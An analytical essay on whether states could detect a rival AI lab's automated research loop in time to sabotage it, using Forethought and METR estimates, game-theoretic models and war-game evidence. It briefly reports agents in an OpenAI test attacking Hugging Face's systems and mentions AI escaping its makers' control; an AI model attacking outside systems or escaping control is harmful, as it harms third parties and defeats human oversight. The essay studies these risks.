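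Human sources matter most for learning a rival's intentions. A foreign intelligence service might learn from logs that AI had proposed most of last month's experiments, but probably not whether the managers saw this as a way to save time or as a bid for an unbeatable lead. Few people would know, and automation could leave even fewer, since the company would need fewer researchers. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen from 27 per cent to 9, which hints at such a change. A foreign service could follow this kind of trend in job advertisements, but ordinary software companies may be hiring fewer beginners too.

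### How fast the loop could run

The time available to the service depends on how quickly AI systems could improve software on a fixed stock of chips. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Amodei's estimate of a fourfold fall in cost each year corresponds to a halving every six months. Human researchers achieved these rates while their numbers and their supply of chips were also growing.

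Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has studied what would happen if AI took over AI research. Its paper *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves only software from loops in which it also improves chip technology or produces more chips. Chip factories take years to build, and outsiders can see them.

A software loop speeds up or slows down depending on the returns to research. Forethought's researchers measure these returns with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. More efficient software allows more or better AI researchers to run on the same chips, so each gain adds to the research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before and the loop becomes an explosion. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding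 new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, and the loop slows down.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on r. Suppose automated research starts out four times as fast as the old pace, so the first doubling takes two months instead of eight, and there is no shortage of chips for experiments.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
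|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 29 per cent shorter | 5.6 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 0.7 | About 35 per cent longer | 20 months |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient, a gain that would take 40 months at the old pace. The fifth doubling comes 14 months later in the slowest case than in the fastest, but an observer would have trouble telling the three cases apart early on. The developer completes its second doubling after 3.4 months in the fastest case and 4.7 months in the slowest, and at that stage even the developer could not be sure which case it was in.

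Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the loop would pack more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent for more than ten years of progress in the same time. Both estimates assume that AI can already do all the work of AI research, and they count only gains from software.

The probabilities come from a simulation over ranges that the researchers chose by judgement. One input, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, rests on interviews, and the essay calls it especially speculative. In a comment beneath the essay, its author accepted that the true uncertainty about this limit is much wider than the simulation allowed. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

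These estimates fit Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast of "months to years" for a recursion better than the days or weeks they attribute to Abecassis. His essay for MIRI says only that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Neither essay offers a calculation. The two sides may also be describing different stages of the process. In the fastest case in the table, the first doubling takes two months, but the tenth would take less than three days if nothing slowed the process. A recursion could therefore take months overall and still be too fast to follow near the end.

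*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, gives dates for a similar process. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that match the best human programmers by March 2027. By September a successor does AI research better than any person, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. OpenBrain also keeps adding chips, so its progress does not come from software alone. The timetable shows what some well-informed forecasters thought possible.

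In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its programming AI, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. One reason to expect such a modest gain is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests can occupy thousands of chips for days. Suppose a project takes ten days, with eight for thinking and programming and two for running the experiment. An AI that thinks and programs a hundred times as fast would still need just over two days, making the project less than five times as fast. Without new chips, the copies would also have to wait for machines to run their experiments. Scarce computing would therefore slow automated AI research and leave more time for sabotage.

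This obstacle may shrink as the loop proceeds, because better algorithms let each experiment use less compute and better researchers waste fewer experiments. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and developers may need a large experiment to find out which.

People also slow the process. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Business Today reports that the company's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people to answer. If Anthropic let the agents proceed without asking, each could in principle do up to five times as much in the same time, given enough chips to run them. Outsiders would see no sign of this change on the day the company made it.

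### What companies revealed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude was doing. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It had not reached level 5 in any area.

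Claude also did the measuring. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026), one agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 tasks, a second investigated how staff had done them, and a third rated AI's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes.

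Anthropic worked out its degree of automation from Slack messages and similar records, the kind of material that Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could reach. A foreign intelligence service that had copied those records could repeat the analysis with its own model. It might have seen the rise in automation from February to August as it happened, months before the public did.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The economist Tom Cunningham and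 others have also judged that the feedback from AI into its own development is so far too weak to cause explosive progress.

Newer and more detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

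According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. But it also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Anthropic therefore had not yet reached an intelligence recursion. METR's central estimate is just below two, so it is closer to the system card's finding than it first appears.

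METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. A foreign intelligence service would face the same problems even if it stole every file that METR saw.

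Espionage could also turn up misleading evidence. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A spy who obtained only that poll might report a twelvefold speed-up, even though progress on the company's index had not quite doubled. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's case on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and question framing of an earlier staff survey.

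Specialists outside the company disagree about such figures too. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research says they would substantially shorten their AI timelines if the gain were shown to be much larger than they expected. The researcher guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if the gain proved much smaller than those people believe. Better measurement could bring the two sides closer, but only someone with access to the company can provide it.

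Outsiders know all these internal figures because the companies published them or invited METR in. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the laboratories. Anthropic nevertheless redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said it was commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. A foreign intelligence service trying to judge how close Anthropic was to a recursion would want much the same evidence.

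Public products would not have filled the gap. The Indian Express reports that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased, and that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, so the public waited about thirteen months for an independent estimate of it. Some of that delay is hard to avoid, because a doubled pace looks at first like one unusually good model, and it takes a series of models to show that the trend has changed.

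### Whether a warning would come in time

The timing condition requires detection lag plus response time to be shorter than the window. The figures below are invented and are in months. In the first row, the service takes four months to discover the loop, and its government takes another five to check the report, decide and carry out the sabotage. The total of nine months is shorter than the twelve-month window, so the sabotage happens in time. In the second row, the loop runs twice as fast, which shortens the window to six months, and sabotage that takes the same nine months happens three months too late.

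| Case | Window | Detection lag | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loop | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 months to spare |
| Fast loop | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 months late |
| Fast loop, better espionage | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 month late |
| Fast loop, standing plans | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 month late |
| Fast loop, both | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 month to spare |
| Fast loop, slowed down | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 month to spare |

Better espionage shortens the detection lag, but an intelligence service has to start looking for an agent or a way into the network before a loop begins. According to Vlădescu, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI may be able to build its own successors in 2027, having earlier expected this by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, a service without access today has little time to gain it.

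Standing plans shorten the response time. A government can study its targets and prepare cyberattacks years ahead, and it can agree in advance who may order them, but it can check a particular warning only after receiving it. METR's check took 11 weeks with the company's help. If a foreign intelligence service took as long working from stolen fragments of information, a three-month response would leave about two weeks for the decision and the attack. Continuous monitoring could shorten the check, because analysts who had followed the company for years would not have to start from nothing.

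A shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress and give rivals more time to react. American export controls may give Washington more time to react to a Chinese loop, but they don't give Beijing more time to react to an American one. Rivals could also use covert sabotage to slow a project while they investigated further, though they would have to attack before they were sure.

These calculations assume that the start of the loop is known, but the service would have to estimate it. If the service discovers the fast loop after four months, two months remain. But if its analysts think the loop began only a month ago, they will tell their government that five months remain. The government may then choose a careful five-month operation and finish three months too late. An early report that AI has taken over most of the research would be much more useful if it also showed when this happened,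 which would require past records as well as current observations.

An incident in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how long it can take to trace what AI agents have done. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI owned the machines and could read the logs, which a foreign intelligence service would have to steal.

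The comparison is weak, however. OpenAI was tracing a brief attack it had not expected, whereas an intelligence service could spend months watching a laboratory it already suspected. The attack also had a victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. Automated research harms nobody outside the company, so no victim would raise the alarm.

### What a late strike would leave

The data centres would be as vulnerable to a missile or an attack on their power lines in the ninth month of the automated research loop as in the first. But the attacker would not know when to act, and the longer it waited, the more improvements the developer would keep after an attack.

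Let g be the factor by which the loop has multiplied what each chip can do, and d the share of the developer's chips that a strike destroys. Compared with its position at the start, the developer keeps effective computing power of

**(1 − d) × g**

If the loop has made software ten times as efficient and the strike destroys 80 per cent of the chips, the developer still has twice the effective computing power it started with. To push it below its starting point, the attacker would have to destroy more than 90 per cent of the chips, or about 97 per cent after the five doublings in the earlier example. This calculation is rough, because some training needs many chips in one place and a strike would disrupt work in other ways. But it shows how it can become too late for a strike to undo the developer's gains, even if the attacker can still hit every building.

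The result also depends on a copy of the software surviving elsewhere. One probably would, and foreign spies may have a copy too. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's most advanced model in February 2027, a month before the company automates its programming. The theft gives China a working system and a good idea of where the American project stands, but it alerts Washington, which tightens the company's security. When a later model alarms some of its makers that autumn, the public learns of it from a memo that an insider leaks to a newspaper.

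A government that stole a model could test it directly instead of guessing at its abilities from intercepted messages. Delaney points out that a country that could keep stealing models deep into an intelligence explosion might never fall far behind, and so would not need sabotage. He adds that China might still be unable to compete with the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them on. In that case, Chinese leaders could know exactly how capable the American system was and still have to decide whether to attack.

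## What happens to stability when a dash cannot be seen

Long before modern AI, political scientists asked why a state would attack a rival merely because the rival was growing stronger. Their explanations depend on what each side can promise and what it can learn about the other. Researchers who have applied these ideas to AI disagree about whether an unclear view of a rival's progress would lead to war.

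### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

War kills people and uses up money, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks what could stop rational leaders from reaching it. One reason he gives is a commitment problem, in which one side would have reason to break the settlement later and no higher authority can enforce it.

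Fearon argues that preventive war comes from this problem and not from the growth of a rival's power in itself. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today the declining state would win 70 per cent of the time, so war is worth 60 to it and 20 to the rising state. Both would prefer a settlement that gives the declining state 65 and the rising state 35. But in a few years the rising state would win 80 per cent of the time. War would then be worth 70 to it, so it would accept no less than 70 in a settlement, leaving at most 30 for the declining state. The declining state can get 60 by fighting now, so it fights. The rising state would willingly promise to keep to the 65–35 split, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

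Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks and quarrels over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights. A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme shift of this kind. A government on the verge of superintelligence might sincerely promise to use it kindly, but afterwards nobody could force it to keep the promise. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that commitment problems like this one, more than anything else, create a significant risk of war in the period before one state gains such an advantage.

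Fearon illustrates preemptive war with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. In many conflicts, people keep their word because they will meet again and a cheat can expect punishment, but Fearon points out that this does not help the gunslingers, because the first betrayal kills the person who would punish it. A government that expects to lose everything if a rival's dash succeeds is in a similar position.

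Fearon's other main answer is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, and would have compromised if Russia had been willing to as well. But they could not correct the Russians' mistake by explaining their plan for winning, because that would have made it less likely to work.

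An AI developer would face the same trade-off. It could reassure a foreign government by showing what its AI systems were working on, but the evidence would include code and results that the government could copy. A denial without evidence would not be reassuring, because the company would issue one whether it was making a dash or only improving a chatbot. Fearon shows that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing from the announcement.

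### Arming that a rival may not notice

Better intelligence can matter a great deal in preventing a war over AI, even though the two states in Fearon's account of the commitment problem understand each other perfectly and fight anyway. Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain why in *Known Unknowns*. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power happen because a government decides to invest in military strength, rather than because, for example, one economy outgrows another, and that a rival may be able to deter that decision.

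If a rival can see a government's investment in a weapon perfectly, it can threaten to attack as soon as the work begins. The government expects this and does not invest, so power does not shift and there is no war. But a government that can invest unnoticed may be tempted to finish the weapon secretly and present it as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

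The perfectly visible case is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for from MAIM, while their critics fear the hidden one. AI progress fits neither case exactly, because some of it happens without any decision to seek dominance. A company that keeps improving its products for commercial reasons may come close to superintelligence through the gradual steps that MIRI calls salami slicing. A shift in power of this kind resembles economic growth. There may be no single decision to deter, and other states would have to choose between accepting the shift and attacking a business that had broken no rule.

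### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on being able to see the rival. A state is watching a foreign AI project and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the project is a dash. Its intelligence service has an alarm, meaning any set of signs it treats as a warning, which sounds in 60 per cent of dashes and 20 per cent of harmless cases. Attacking harms the watching state by 10 units and stops a dash half the time. An unstopped dash harms it by either 100 or 300 units, depending on how much of its security it would lose.

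Of 1,000 such projects, about 100 would be dashes, and the alarm would sound for 60 of them. It would also sound for 180 of the 900 harmless projects. The chance of a dash after an alarm is therefore 60 in 240, or 25 per cent. The alarm would stay silent for 40 dashes and 720 harmless projects, so the chance of a dash after silence is about 5 per cent.

Let p be the chance of a dash and L the loss if nobody stops it. An attack removes half the expected loss, so it is worth its cost if

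**½ × p × L > 10**

The state should attack if the chance of a dash is above 20 per cent when the loss is 100, or above about 7 per cent when the loss is 300.

| Loss from an unstopped dash | Blind state (10% chance of a dash) | State with the alarm, after it sounds (25%) | State with the alarm, after silence (about 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never attacks | Attacks | Holds back |
| 300 | Always attacks | Attacks | Holds back |

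A state without the alarm treats every project alike. If the loss is 100, it attacks none of them, so a rival can dash safely. If the loss is 300, it attacks them all on suspicion alone, and nine out of ten of its targets are harmless. The rival gains nothing by holding back in either case.

The rival is deterred by the gap between how often a dash raises an alarm, 60 per cent of the time, and how often a harmless project does, 20 per cent. Suppose that a successful dash is worth 100 to the rival and a harmless project is worth 20, and that any attack brings an extra punishment C, whether or not it stops the project. If the watching state attacks after every alarm, it attacks 60 per cent of dashes and stops 30 per cent of all dashes, so a dash is worth 70 − 0.6C to the rival. It also attacks 20 per cent of harmless projects and stops 10 per cent of them all, so a harmless project is worth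 18 − 0.2C. The rival therefore does better to hold back if C is above 130.

If the state attacks every project, a dash is worth 50 − C and a harmless project 10 − C, where C is the punishment. The dash is worth 40 more however large C is, so even a severe punishment deters nobody from dashing. A better alarm makes a milder threat sufficient. If the state attacked only when the alarm sounded, and it sounded in 90 per cent of dashes and 10 per cent of harmless cases, any punishment above 50 would be enough.

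An intelligence service could also catch 90 per cent of dashes by becoming more suspicious in general, but it might then raise the alarm in half of all harmless cases too. The gap between the two rates would still be 40 points, but only about 17 per cent of alarms would be real. With a loss of 100, the state would have no reason to act on any of them, so the rival would be freer to dash even though the service was catching more dashes.

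The 10 per cent chance of a dash would change with the rival's behaviour. If the alarm deterred most dashes, a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false. The state should stop acting on the alarm once it thinks the chance of a dash is below about 8 per cent with a loss of 100, or about 2 per cent with a loss of 300. The rival could then dash safely until it did so often enough for the state to act on alarms again. If the punishment is large enough to deter, the two sides may settle near that point, with an occasional dash and some ignored alarms.

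At that point, with a loss of 300, fourteen of every fifteen attacks hit a harmless project. More reliable weapons would make this worse. If an attack always stopped a dash, the state could justify attacking on half as much suspicion, and twenty-nine of every thirty attacks would hit a harmless project. This is a problem for anyone who wants to strengthen MAIM by making sabotage more effective, though a state with better weapons would also suffer less from the real dashes it noticed.

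The example leaves out retaliation, gradual progress and mistakes about how accurate the alarm is. Because nobody knows the real values, it shows only whether each quantity pushes a government toward or away from attacking, not how likely an attack is.

### What researchers have concluded about AI

Research on preventive war over AI comes largely from RAND and mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, considers how AGI would change them, and works through three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

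That conclusion is based on argument and historical knowledge, since no state has ever had such a monopoly. It does not contradict Delaney's much higher estimate for sabotage, because a covert cyberattack can delay a project without starting a war.

If Burdette and Demelash are right about the monopoly, MAIM's proponents are worrying mainly about the less dangerous of two periods. In the worked example, already having AGI might reduce a state's cost of attacking from 10 to 2. The state should then attack whenever the chance of a dash was above 4 per cent, even with a loss of only 100. It would attack even when its alarm had not gone off. Countries that were trying to catch up could expect attacks whatever they did, and would have a strong reason to hide their work.

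A later version of the paper is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses it in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2025), where he writes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They could explain to governments how much AI might change the world, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark does not think the case for informing leaders is conclusive, even though keeping them ignorant sounds absurd.

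In the worked example, a government that cannot see its rival's progress goes from never attacking to always attacking once it is persuaded that it would lose 300 rather than 100 from an unstopped dash. Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to come to understand the stakes. If that happens before officials can see what their rivals are doing, the result may be attacks on suspicion rather than deterrence. Better information about the technology in general is safest when governments also get better information about particular projects.

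#### A race that neither country wants

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a different choice, in which two countries each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets there first, and its AGI is more dangerous if it accelerated. Neither country can attack the other in this game.

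If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both tend to accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did. If the perceived risks are larger, they no longer face that dilemma. They may still accelerate, but an agreement to go slowly becomes easier to sustain.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that being first is worth 100 more than being second, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. An AGI built in a hurry harms each country by R. If R is below about 33, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and if R is above 100, neither does. Between those values, each does best to copy the other. If its rival is going slowly, a country can keep the danger low by doing the same. If its rival is already racing,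 going slowly removes only part of the danger and makes the country less likely to be first.

In this middle range, the outcome depends on what each country believes about the other. With R at 40, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 per cent likely to do so. Two governments that would both prefer to go slowly could therefore race because neither can see that the other is willing to wait. If R is below 33, seeing each other clearly would not help by itself, because each would want to accelerate even if it knew the other was going slowly.

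Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks. This makes the game easier to solve, but it leaves out one of the most likely sources of trouble between the United States and China. The two governments may disagree about whether a hurried AGI would be a catastrophe or a triumph, and each may misjudge what the other believes.

#### Sabotage as the normal policy

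*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the choices open to the United States and China. In its first game, the two countries choose once, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the dominant equilibrium, and it leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

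Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because game theorists usually expect people who will meet again to cooperate more. One possible reason, suggested by Fearon's gunslingers, is that a promise of future cooperation is worth little to a country that may not survive the present round.

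Root's result is a problem for MAIM, which depends on states expecting sabotage only if they dash. In his first game, each side sabotages the other regardless of what the other has done, so good intelligence alone would not change the outcome.

Root is more hopeful when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, including misuse of AI, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not do what its makers intended. These risks could lead the two countries to cooperate to stop AGI from spreading. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation becomes easier as the danger to both sides grows. The two studies share much of their structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Both results also depend on the values the researchers give to winning, losing and disaster.

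#### People playing the part of governments

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop war game about the development of AI. It typically has four teams, some of which play governments such as those of China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

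This supports the idea that a government might attack because it fears a shift in power. The players also behaved differently from the countries in Abraham's model, which cannot choose force. A game can bring out an option that its designers had not considered, or show that informed people find a supposedly unthinkable step tempting. It cannot show how often real leaders would take that step, because the players risk nobody's life, know the game will end in a few hours, and have come to play a game about powerful AI.

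War games are especially weak evidence about visibility because the organisers decide what each team finds out about the others and when. If they tell the Chinese team that the American team is about to deploy a transformative system, its players can argue about whether to attack, but they do not have to wonder whether the report is true. A better test would give some teams false alarms, hide real dashes from others, and compare what they did. This would show how people respond to poor intelligence, but it could not show how poor real intelligence would be.

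### When each side fears the other's attack

Arnold argues that a fearful state's readiness to attack gives its rival a reason to strike first. If so, the rival's preparations to strike give the first state more reason to be afraid. This spiral of mutual preemption could begin even if neither side was making a dash.

Whether the spiral runs out of control depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose each state has a 10 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and adds half of the chance it thinks its rival will attack. Both settle at 20 per cent. From the same 10 per cent, they settle at 50 per cent if each adds four-fifths of the other's chance, and both become certain to attack if each adds nine-tenths. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is preparing to attack will probably respond more strongly to rumours, which is why Arnold connects the spiral to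 poor visibility.

But preemption makes sense only if the side that attacks first gains something by it. A country that bombs its rival's data centres does not protect its own, because the rival can still use its missiles and hackers to strike back, leaving both without their AI projects. In Fearon's analysis, if attacking first improves a state's odds of winning, the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. If it only reduces the attacker's losses from fighting, there is less room for a deal, but this commitment problem does not arise.

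Arnold's spiral is therefore most plausible in two situations. In one, the first attack also disables the rival's means of attack, for example by crippling its cyber forces. In the other, a state close to superintelligence expects to use it for defense or attack within days, so the side that delays an attack loses the chance to make one. If neither holds, each government can wait for better evidence about whether its rival is preparing to attack, although it may still fear the rival's dash. Arnold is right that fear can reinforce itself, but his mechanism depends on an advantage from striking first, which most forms of sabotage would not provide.

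### Whether a long period of doubt is worse than a fast race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the time before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important is coming but not how close anyone is. They cannot tell defensive work from offensive work, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

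Kreps concludes that fast progress might be safer than slow progress if other countries could track it. For example, if doubt about a rival's AI brought a 2 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent over 5 years and 33 per cent over 20. She expects full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away, so the doubt would last a long time.

A faster race would reduce the total risk only if it did not make each year much more dangerous. At 10 per cent a year, five years of racing would carry a risk of about 41 per cent, more than the slow race carries over 20 years. Kreps deals with this by assuming moderate transparency, in which governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. A fast race that rivals can observe might well be safer than a slow one that they cannot. But a government worried about a secret dash does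 not have that transparency.

Kreps recognises that countries may not want to be open. Code is easier to hide than missiles, and a state that reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own may fall behind. She thinks openness could grow in small, verifiable steps because even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic misunderstanding. She also hopes AGI would help governments predict how others will interpret their actions. That help would come only after the dangerous period, unless earlier systems could provide some of it.

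Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies under pressure spend less time testing their models, and three leading developers have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do so. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He says companies' decisions already change the competitive balance within weeks or months. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to reliably assess one change before the next made its assessment out of date.

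Brundage's argument is more persuasive than Kreps's when rivals cannot see each other's progress. A shorter race leaves fewer years in which to make a mistake, but it also leaves less time to detect and stop a dash, which pressures governments to skip the checks that prevent mistakes. Kreps's argument holds only if the detection lag shrinks at least as fast as the time available to respond. The public waited a long time for an independent estimate of Anthropic's faster pace, which is a reason not to assume that it will.

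### How much a missed dash would cost

Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, the shift in power that might justify a preventive war would be much smaller than MAIM's proponents fear, and so would the harm from failing to detect a dash.

Fearon begins by noting that before 1945 a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy them even if it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares conflict between nuclear powers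 to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win.

To escape this situation, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. The country could not reliably estimate its chance of success, however intelligent the system that planned the strike.

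The rival could also make the attacker's task harder. It could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict without information the attacker lacks. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country or place weapons on the seabed. Fearon notes that Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo.

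Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. They and Fearon disagree about how far intelligence can make up for missing information and untested equipment. Fearon's case is stronger for a single sudden attack, because a country that gets it slightly wrong loses several cities. His case is weaker over a longer period, in which a country with superintelligence could gather information, build new weapons and test many of the parts. He replies that the other side would use that time to adapt. Whether it could adapt fast enough depends on the size of the lead and whether anyone had noticed it.

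In the worked example, accepting Fearon's view is like lowering the loss from 300 to 100. A government that cannot see its rival's projects would then stop attacking on suspicion. It would also fail to deter a dash, but missing one would do it less harm. Mazarr gives a different reason to think the stakes are lower. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, and thinks that its practical advantages will often take years to appear. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on all the others, and governments would have several chances to notice what they had missed.

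Fearon's argument does not cover every fear that could lead to an attack. A threat to destroy cities protects a nuclear state's survival, but it may not protect a country without nuclear weapons, or a disputed territory that its defender values less than its own survival. Fearon mentions a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting might disable American forces early on. Nuclear retaliation also offers no protection against an AI that has escaped its makers' control, so a government that fears this would find little reassurance in its nuclear submarines. Fearon says he has no considered view on artificial entities that threaten security on their own account.

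Leaders would also have to believe Fearon's argument. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it wrongly thought that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces. Fearon thinks a deliberate disarming strike is unlikely, but he accepts that fear of one could make a crisis more dangerous, and that efforts to make nuclear forces safer could create risks too. Governments could reduce the danger by protecting their nuclear forces before anyone thought that a rival had found a way to destroy them.

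### Whether ignorance can keep the peace

A state that does not detect its rival's dash to superintelligence has no reason to attack, and a government that knows its information is poor may also be cautious. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which carries the summary of a RAND analysis, says that uncertainty about AGI could discourage leaders from taking great risks when they do not know how large or how near the danger is, but could also make the pressure for preventive action especially strong.

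Uncertainty about a rival's intentions can give a fearful government a reason to attack, but uncertainty about whether an attack would work is a reason to wait. In the worked example, a blind state with 300 to lose attacks because it expects a 50 per cent chance of stopping a dash. If it expected only a 20 per cent chance, it would hold back, because attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a dash were at least 17 per cent. A government might reason this way if it suspects that the rival has copied its models to unknown sites.

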